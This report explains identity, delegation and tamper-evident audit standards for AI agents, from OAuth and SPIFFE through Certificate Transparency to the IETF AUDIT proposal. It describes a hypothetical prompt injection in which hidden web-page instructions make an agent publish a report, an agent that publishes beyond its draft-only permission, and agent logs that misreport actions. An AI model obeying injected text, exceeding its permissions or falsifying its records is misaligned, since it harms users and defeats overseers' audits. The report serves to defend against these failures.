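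For the market report, the user signs in to the heating company's authorization server and approves the report agent's three actions. The agent later asks the server to exchange its token for a narrower one that the chart agent can use. An extension called Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, defines this request. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
{ "issuer":   "auth.heating.example",
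  "subject":  "user-4",
  "audience": "data.heating.example",
  "scope":    "read-sales-table",
  "expires":  "2026-03-02 11:00",
  "act": { "subject": "spiffe://chartfirm.example/chart-agent",
    "act": { "subject": "spiffe://heating.example/report-agent" } } }
```

The `act` ("actor") entries show that the chart agent is acting for the user and that the report agent acted before it. The audience is the only server that should accept the token.

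The company's authorization server signs all of this with a single signature. The overseer can't verify from the token that the user or the report agent made their grants, so she has to trust the server or inspect its logs. Token Exchange also requires services to base their decision on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one; that depends on the server's policy.

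The names beginning with `spiffe://` come from SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, or workloads. SPIFFE software on the company's server checks details of the report agent's process, such as which program it is and which account it uses, then issues a short-lived certificate or token. The agent uses this to identify itself to the authorization server, so nobody has to leave a permanent password in its files.

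SPIFFE works most easily within one company, though two companies can exchange the keys they need to check each other's workloads. An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is developing standards for requests that pass through several systems.

SPIFFE identifies the agent's process but doesn't grant it access to anything. An ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it, so if the chart agent's token leaked into a log, a thief could use it until 11:00. NIST recommends DPoP, an addition to OAuth that requires the agent to also prove it holds a particular key.

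### Crossing organisations, revocation and privacy

| | Verifiable credentials and DIDs | OAuth with SPIFFE or WIMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing organisations | A stranger can check the signatures if its software supports the DID method and the permission terms | Easiest if the companies have registered each other's agents or exchanged keys |
| Revocation | The verifier must check the status of every grant in the chain | The server stops issuing tokens, but existing ones may work until they expire |
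| Privacy | The holder can hide some fields, but a fixed DID links a user's activities | The authorization server can log every token request |
| Existing use | Mostly prototypes for agents | Widespread for ordinary software, partial for agents |

The main argument for credentials is that agents work across organisations. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturer whose agent checks stock at several suppliers. OAuth lets programs register automatically, but the agent would have to register separately with every supplier. Registration also gives the supplier no cryptographic proof of what the manufacturer authorised.

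Another option is SCIM, a protocol for copying account records from one company's systems to another's. Diaconu and colleagues note that on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the copies update only every 20 to 40 minutes. In the example trace, the report agent's run took 48 seconds, so it would have finished before the chart firm received the agent's record.

Credentials avoid this wait, but a company still has to decide whom to trust. Diaconu and colleagues give the example of an American bank that receives a signed statement that a European agent complies with EU privacy law. The bank must judge whether that satisfies its own rules.

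If the user cancels the task at 10:20 with OAuth, the authorization server stops issuing tokens for it, but the data server may accept the chart agent's existing token until 11:00 unless it checks each request with the authorization server. With credentials, the user revokes grant-1. The data server must then check both grants, because grant-2 has not been revoked and would still pass on its own. Neither method can take back a table that the chart agent has already downloaded.

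An employee has little reason to mind that her employer's authorization server logs her agent's requests. Logging is a bigger concern when a large technology company runs the server for someone's personal agent, because the company could learn which services the agent visits. Credentials can avoid this because a verifier can check them without contacting the issuer about each one.

SpruceID, which sells credential software, asked NIST to test the two approaches to delegation against each other. This would be useful because most arguments for either approach come from its developers or from companies that sell it.

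The approaches can also work together. Diaconu and colleagues propose that an agent identify itself to an OAuth server with a web address that leads to its description, and use verifiable credentials to prove what its home organisation has authorised. The chart firm could then deal with the report agent without registering it first. The proposal also covers chains of grants, in which permissions can only narrow from one grant to the next.

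Employees of Cisco, Amazon Web Services and two smaller firms wrote this draft. It is an individual draft, which means no IETF working group has adopted it, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed.

### KYA-OS

The Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing a framework that relies more fully on DIDs and verifiable credentials. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated the framework in March 2026 under the name MCP-I, after the Model Context Protocol. A month later, the foundation renamed it KYA-OS, for "Know Your Agent Operating System", because it wanted the framework to cover other protocols too.

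The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance to KYA-OS. Level 1 products can use existing login identifiers, which makes the framework easy to adopt. Level 2 requires decentralized identifiers (DIDs), signed delegation and revocation. Level 3 adds audit records that can't be altered and management of an agent from its creation to its retirement. An overseer would need to know a product's level, because a level 1 product might not provide a signed delegation chain.

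In early demonstrations, agents bought goods for consumers, and the merchant could verify the agent and the human buyer and check that the buyer had given permission. By April 2026 a task force was refining the specification and building prototypes. The foundation reported growing interest and new members but gave no usage figures.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have a strong reason to want proof of permission, because someone has to bear the cost when a customer says she never approved a purchase. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 uses mandates, signed records of what a customer wants to buy and has agreed to pay.

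Suppose the report agent has to buy the chart from the chart firm. If the user is present, the firm sends an exact offer, such as one chart for €40, and the user signs a cart mandate for it. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions, such as one chart for at most €50 before noon, and the agent can then complete any purchase that meets them. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

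In a dispute, the bank can compare the purchase with the terms the user signed. A charge of €60 would clearly exceed the limit. A poor chart for €40 would be harder to judge, because an intent mandate can also describe the request in ordinary language. The agent writes this description and the user confirms it, so her signature shows that she accepted the agent's wording, which may differ from what she asked for.

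Visa introduced a rival scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, a month later. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes it as a way to verify AI agents cryptographically when they make payments. The number of companies behind a scheme does not show how many purchases use it. Mandates also cover only purchases, so they would show who approved paying for the chart but not who approved publishing the report.

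### NIST's work and current use

NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a short concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, manage their keys and revoke their access. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

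NIST is mainly considering standards that companies already use. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol among the candidates, but not verifiable credentials. The project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now. It would cover the heating company's own agent but not an agent from a firm the company doesn't know, which is the case that supporters of credentials designed their schemes to handle.

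The August post advises companies to register each agent separately and give it narrow permissions that soon expire. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's ten tenets for designing such systems. Companies would still need products or protocols to put the tenets into practice.

Many companies are far from following this advice. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate parties with their own identities. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which include those of ordinary programs as well as agents. The analysis found 144 non-human identities for every human one, and a company with that many can't manage them by hand.

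The tools that agents connect to are often unprotected too. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Diaconu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of remote servers for the protocol. A large share of those servers offered tools without checking who was calling, and many that did use OAuth had set it up insecurely.

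Otsuka and colleagues assess SPIFFE and WIMSE together and rate only that pair as ready for production. HashiCorp, for instance, has added SPIFFE to Vault, its product for storing passwords and keys. The rating seems generous to WIMSE, which NIST still calls emerging. Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth "partial" because it handles one grant well but not a chain of them, and because nothing links its permissions to what an agent is able to do. They found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of grants.

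### Valid credentials and unpredictable behaviour

Otsuka and colleagues raise a deeper objection that better standards would not remove. A credential records what was true when somebody issued or checked it. The same agent may then respond differently to the same input, and text on a web page or a change to the agent's settings may alter its behaviour before it acts. A credential can prove which agent is making a request but not what it will do. They conclude that further engineering won't be enough and call for basic research into how to compare an agent's declared identity with its behaviour.

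One reply is that credentials don't predict people's behaviour either. An employer can decide which doors an employee's badge opens without knowing what she will do behind them. NIST takes a similar view of agents and argues that existing standards are the right foundation. If the report agent's token doesn't permit publishing and the publishing system checks the token, the agent can't use it to publish, however it behaves.

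This reply works for actions outside the agent's permission but not for harmful actions within it. The report agent had permission to read the association's page and write a draft, so no access rule would have caught its mistake of leaving out the words "in Germany".

An outsider can also exploit an agent's permissions. Suppose the user does allow publication, and the newspaper's page contains hidden instructions for the agent to publish the unfinished report at once. The token is valid and the action is within its scope. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. They propose checking every tool call against a record of who granted authority and a record of which content prompted the action. A request that came from a web page should not be carried out with the user's authority. But the second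 record is hard to keep, for the same reason that a log can't show which page the 12% came from.

Individually permitted actions can also add up to something nobody approved. The chart agent might ask for one regional table at a time until it held most of the sales database. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit this accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

A company could ask a person to approve each important step, but NIST warns of consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this by sending login requests to someone's phone until she approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks permission dozens of times a day can have the same effect, and its record of signed approvals would then be poor evidence that anyone had considered the requests. Some AI companies are testing a single approval of the agent's whole plan instead.

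### Identifying agents can expose their users

Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, accepts that identifying agents can be useful. If an agent exceeds its user's travel budget, for example, a record of who was involved and what they had permission to do would help settle who pays. But she argues that what a service needs to know about an agent depends on its purpose, and that the service may not need to identify the agent. Knowing which software sent a request does not show whether to allow it, and a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

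Her concern is what services could learn by combining records. A person's visits to airline websites suggest that they are planning a trip. Their instructions to an agent could reveal that they need a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and arrives in time for a job interview their employer doesn't know about. No party to the booking needs all of this information, but services could assemble it by matching their records if they all received the same identifier for that person, much as advertisers already track people across websites.

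The standards that would most help an overseer can make this worse. A delegation chain includes the user, her agent and its sub-agents by design, and it may also carry her instructions. At the same IETF meeting, participants in a separate session considered a proposal for tracing agents' delegations and actions.

SpruceID is stricter about attribution and wants every agent that does work to have a unique identifier tied to the organisation that owns it, with a chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. NIST makes a narrower case, based on fields such as payments and health records, where people must not be able to deny later what they did. Agents that use borrowed passwords make denial easy. The KYA-OS demonstrations also revealed the human buyer's identity to the merchant, although merchants do not always need a customer's name to accept payment.

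These positions conflict less if different parties hold different parts of the record. The chart firm needs proof that the heating company authorised the order and will pay for it. It doesn't need to know which employee asked for the chart, so the token could carry an identifier that only the company can link to her. OpenID Connect already lets a login provider give each service a different identifier for the same user. The overseer could still look up the employee in the company's records after a complaint. The chart firm and the company's other suppliers would have no shared identifier to compare.

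Someone who uses a personal agent has no employer to keep a record linking the agent to them. A login provider could keep it, but would then know which services the agent deals with. Single-use credentials would reveal less, but might prevent an investigator from finding out who authorised a fraudulent agent.

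## Tamper-evident audit logs, from web certificates to AI agents, 2013 to 2026

The delegation chain shows that the user allowed only a draft. The overseer still depends on the heating company's log to find out what the report agent did, and the company may be at fault. It could rewrite the log after the complaint and sign the new version. Linking the entries by hash, as in Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail, doesn't prevent this if the company holds the only copy, because it can change one entry and recompute all the later hashes. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found little about how agent systems protect their traces from such changes.

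Browser makers had a similar problem with certificate authorities in 2011. They responded with public logs that let outsiders detect rewritten entries, and developers have since used the method for software releases and encryption keys. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes extending the method to the actions of AI agents.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

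In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Browsers accepted them because DigiNotar was on their trust lists. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not warn the public. The attack became known in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, and it went bankrupt in September.

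Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, could not rule out further false certificates. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering in the logs.

In June 2013 Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published the specification for Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to public logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The authority normally puts the timestamps inside the certificate, where browsers look for them. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered, which is necessary because a log's operator doesn't know whether a certificate is false.

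Certificate authorities had little reason to publish their mistakes, so browser makers gave them one. In 2015 Chrome began to require logging for certificates with extended identity checks. Later that year the logs revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission, and Google told Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to all public authorities for certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018 and Firefox in February 2025. No law requires logging, but most visitors to a site with an unlogged certificate now see an error page. Chrome can verify the logs' signatures and requires timestamps from at least two different operators, whereas Internet Explorer, which had also rewarded sites for sending P3P codes, could not check whether the codes were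 true.

The logs still depend on someone reading them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority that Microsoft trusted, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare offers customers a service that monitors such logs, but the company learned of the certificates only in September 2025 because its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses.

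### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose that a log holds eight records of the report agent's run:

```
                     root
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
      /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
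    h1    h2  h3    h4   h5    h6  h7    h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of the first record, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 written one after the other, and so on up to the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

The overseer has a copy of the third record and wants to know whether it is in the log. The operator sends her three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and her software does the following:

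1. It hashes the record to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

A false record would give a different hash in step 1 and so a different root in step 4. (Certificate Transparency also puts a 0 before each record and a 1 before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.)

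The proof has three hashes because the tree has three levels above the records, and 2³ = 8. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a million entries need 20 and a billion need 30. With a simple chain of hashes, the overseer's software would have to work through every later entry. The overseer also doesn't see the other seven records, which may be confidential.

### Rewritten histories and split views

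Suppose the overseer's office kept the log's signed root from March, when it held only the first four records. That root was h1234. In May the log has eight records, and the operator has to show that the first four are unchanged. This consistency proof is a single hash, h5678. Her software hashes the old root with it and compares the result with the new root:

hash(old root + h5678) = new root.

If the company had meanwhile changed the third record from "published" to "saved draft", h3, h34 and h1234 would all change. The new root would no longer be computed from the old one, and the company could not find a hash that made the equation hold. The overseer would know that someone had changed at least one of the first four records, but not which or why.

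The proof is this short only because the first four records fill half the tree. If the old root covered six records, the operator would send h1234, h56 and h78, and her software would make two checks:

old root = hash(h1234 + h56)

new root = hash(h1234 + hash(h56 + h78)).

A log can fail its integrity check even when its operator is honest. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, damaged a certificate log run by DigiCert. Outside monitors noticed that the entries no longer matched the signed root, and the log could not accept further certificates.

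A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one for the overseer and one for the customer. Each tree would pass every check on its own, and the overseer and customer would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Some log operators therefore ask outside witnesses to check and sign each new root. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone who fears a compromised log to register records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

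### SCITT's signed statements and receipts

Merkle trees can also be used for data other than certificates. The Go programming language has used one since 2019 to check that every developer who downloads a given version of a package receives the same code. The IETF's *BOF Requests*, a list of proposals for exploratory sessions, includes an approved request from 2023 on key transparency, which would let users of a messaging app check that the service gives everyone the same public key for a contact. PGP had left this problem to its users.

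SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), for which the IETF approved a session in 2022, extends the method to signed statements of any kind. In the heat-pump case it could work as follows:

1. The chart firm signs a statement, for example that its agent drew the chart from a sales table with a certain hash.
2. A transparency service, the operator of the log, checks the statement against its registration policy, which determines who may register statements and of what type.
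3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion like the three hashes above.
4. The firm stores the receipt with the statement. The overseer can later check both without contacting the service.

A certificate log's timestamp is only a promise to include an entry, while a SCITT receipt proves that the service has included it. Neither shows that the entry is true, but the chart firm can't later replace a statement it has registered.

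### What remote attestation adds

A dishonest company could change the program that writes its log to record "saved draft" whenever the agent publishes. The company could then sign and register the false record within seconds. Remote attestation makes this harder by providing signed evidence of which software was running. The IETF published its architecture for remote attestation, RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), in January 2023.

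Typically, a security chip in the server hashes each program as it loads. When asked, the chip uses a built-in key to sign these hashes and a fresh random value. A verifier compares the hashes with those of approved software, checks the manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and issues a signed result. The overseer can then rely on this result without having to understand the chip's evidence. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest also recording when a record has no such evidence.

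Attestation identifies the program and its configuration, but the approved program may have a bug, or a web page may mislead the model it runs. The chips also have weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server extract its attestation keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. The heating company has physical access to any server on its premises, so evidence from a machine in another firm's data centre would be more convincing.

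Since 2024, Apple has combined attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too large for its phones. Apple publishes the hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and a phone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running software from that log. Researchers can inspect the listed software, but the log does not record what the model did with any request.

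### Existence, authenticity and completeness

Three properties of a record need different evidence:

| Property | Evidence | What the overseer could conclude about a record that the agent saved a draft |
|---|---|---|
| It existed by a certain time | A receipt from a transparency log | The company did not write it after the complaint |
| It is authentic | A signature, and attestation of the program that made it | It came unaltered from the approved recording program |
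| Nothing is missing from the log | Records from other parties, or systems that refuse unrecorded actions | The agent did not also publish the report |

Even when a record has both a receipt and an attestation, the company may have left the publishing step out of the log. The company can also leave out any other step before registering it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records to reach the log before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network permits, which keeps the time between an action and its registration short.

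Certificate Transparency logs are nearly complete because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. An attacker can still create an unlogged certificate, but can't use it against most people. The heating company could copy this by having its publishing system reject any request without a receipt. Every publication through that system would then have an entry in the log. The rule wouldn't help with the blog post that the agent read and failed to log, because a public website sends its pages to anyone who requests them.

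### Separate records and a shared context

Kühlewind, of the network company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, combine these methods in a design for auditing agents. Birkholz also co-wrote the SCITT and RATS architectures. In one example from the design, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

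In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software logs what she asked for and approved, the agent's software logs what it did and delegated, and each service's software logs the requests it received. No central observer records everything. An audit context travels with every request so that an auditor can join these logs later. It contains an identifier for the whole task, the identifier of the preceding event, the party acting, and the party for whom it acts. OpenTelemetry already passes on the first two, but Kühlewind and Birkholz would have to add identity, delegation and permission. The context could go in a web request's header or inside an OAuth token.

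They define four types of record:

| Type | What it records | In the heat-pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a draft |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The publishing system receives the report |
| Delegation | A grant of authority from one party to another, with its limits | The report agent lets the chart agent read one table until 11:00 |
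| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do, and who caused it | The user approves publication at 10:40 |

A simplified action record might be:

```
{ "event_id": "act-9",  "trace_id": "trace-17",  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T10:16:00Z",
  "actor": "report-agent",  "on_behalf_of": "user-4",
  "action": { "target": "website", "operation": "publish" },
  "authorization": { "scope": ["save-draft"] } }
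```

The parent, `int-1`, is the interaction record with the user's request for a draft. The overseer can see that the agent published at 10:16, when it had permission only to save a draft. The company might honestly believe otherwise, because the transition records show that the user did approve publication, but 24 minutes after it happened. A log with only the final permissions would not have shown that the approval came late.

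The design's overview assigns action records to the agent, but its definition of an action record places it where the action took effect, which would usually be at the service. An auditor needs to know which of them wrote the record, because the agent and the service may have different reasons to get it wrong. Services are also supposed to write "service records", which are not among the four types.

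### Why an agent's own log is weak evidence

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that an auditor should not trust the agent. An agent's log of its own actions can help its developers find faults, but the agent's errors may also affect the log. If the report agent mistook a publishing command for a saving command, it would probably record a saved draft. The company that runs the agent also has a motive to edit the log after a complaint, and an intruder who takes over the agent can tamper with the log, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

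The design therefore calls for an auditing service separate from the user, the agent and the tools. It should collect what can be observed from outside the agent, sign the records with its own key and register them. Kühlewind and Birkholz make an independent service a condition of accountability in one place, but elsewhere they allow the agent's host program to do the recording if a transparency log holds the results. They also describe an arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with, which they concede requires more trust in each operator.

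That arrangement still has some value for the overseer. If the chart firm received the report agent's record in March, the heating company can't produce a different version in May without contradicting the firm's copy. But that copy shows only what the report agent reported in March, which may have been wrong from the start. Having a separate program keep the record protects better against such an error.

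### When the agent's and the service's records disagree

Suppose the agent's record for 10:16 gives the operation as `save-draft`, but the publishing system's record gives it as `publish`. Both records contain the identifier `trace-17` and the same parent, so the overseer's software can match them and flag the conflict.

The publishing system's record is the better evidence at first sight, because it describes the request as it arrived and not as the agent reported it. But a fault in that system might have put a draft online, and the team that runs it would then have a reason to blame the agent. The overseer could look at three further things:

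- The request itself. If the agent signed it and the publishing system kept it, she can read which operation the agent asked for. If it was `publish`, the agent's record is false. If it was `save-draft`, the publishing system is at fault.
- The receipts. If both records have receipts from that morning, neither party invented its version after the complaint. A record that someone registered in May deserves more suspicion.
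- The attestations. If the agent's recording program was the approved version, a doctored program is unlikely, and she should look for a bug in the approved one.

The heating company runs both the agent and the publishing system, so it could falsify both records. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't claim to solve collusion among all the operators. With an outside log, the company would at least have to do any falsifying on the morning of 2 March, two months before the customer complained.

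Missing records can also reveal a problem. If the company's data server recorded three requests from the chart agent, and the chart firm's log contains one, the overseer knows that two are missing and can ask what they were for. This works only if the service keeps records and hands them over. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention another unsolved case, in which a service refuses to keep them. The blog may lack records simply because its owner doesn't take part in the scheme. To catch an unlogged visit to the blog, the company would have to record the agent's web traffic at its own network gateway.

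### Privacy in a log that nobody can edit

Public logs expose information their users would prefer to hide. Certificate logs contain the names of internal servers and unreleased products, and attackers search them for targets. An agent's records are more sensitive because they may contain the user's instructions, the model's reasoning and the data it worked on. An operator can't quietly delete an entry later, because the log is designed to reveal deletions.

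Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want the log to hold only a hash of each conversation, while the company stores the text under its own controls. The company could then delete the text when the law requires it and leave the hash in the log. For short records, the company should add a random value before hashing, as SD-JWT does.

Even from a log of hashes, a reader can learn that an interaction took place and when. Each service that receives the audit context can learn more. The chart firm could use the shared identifier and the links between events to estimate the size of the heating company's task and how the company had divided it. The delegation chain would list everyone involved before the request reached the firm. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that companies already mine ordinary tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

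They suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless identifier at the company's boundary and keeping the key to it in the company's store. Each service could also get a different identifier, or the identifier could be encrypted so that only an auditor can read it. These measures would address much of Flanagan's worry about services that combine their records on one person. But they also give the company control over the information that joins the records, so the overseer needs a legal right to demand it.

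### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle were fellow proponents. The group would develop record formats, ways to pass on the audit context, and advice for companies. It would not set auditing policies or decide what counts as compliance.

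The first objection came from Thomas Fossati of the engineering organisation Linaro, who saw a lot of overlap with at least four existing groups: OAuth, WIMSE, SCITT and RATS. Birkholz (2026) passed on his comment in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Fossati called the overlap "both good and bad" and advised telling those groups early. In the same discussion, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind answered that the new group would define no identity methods of its own, and added a sentence to the charter saying so. The request lists only the data model for records as entirely new.

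Relying on other groups' work has a drawback. Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom tokens instead of OAuth. This matters in practice because many organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July and gave no reason in its public entry. It had also declined a request on collaboration among agents in January 2026, then approved a revised one by June. AUDIT also got a session after its refusal, at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda listed talks on consumers, cloud computing and recorded conversations, followed by half an hour of open discussion about the charter. Such sessions are only advisory, and the IETF's leadership decides whether to create a group. On 1 December, Flanagan still described traceability for agents as something the standards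 community was exploring.

The components of the audit design are further along than the complete design. Browsers check certificate logs every day, and Apple's phones check attestations against a log. The May request named no finished software for the audit design, only OpenTelemetry as a possible place to build it. The field names in the September draft are placeholders, so a company that adopted them now would probably have to change them later. The heating company could get some of the protection without waiting for a standard by having a separate program record the agent's requests and send the log's latest root to the company's outside auditor every evening.
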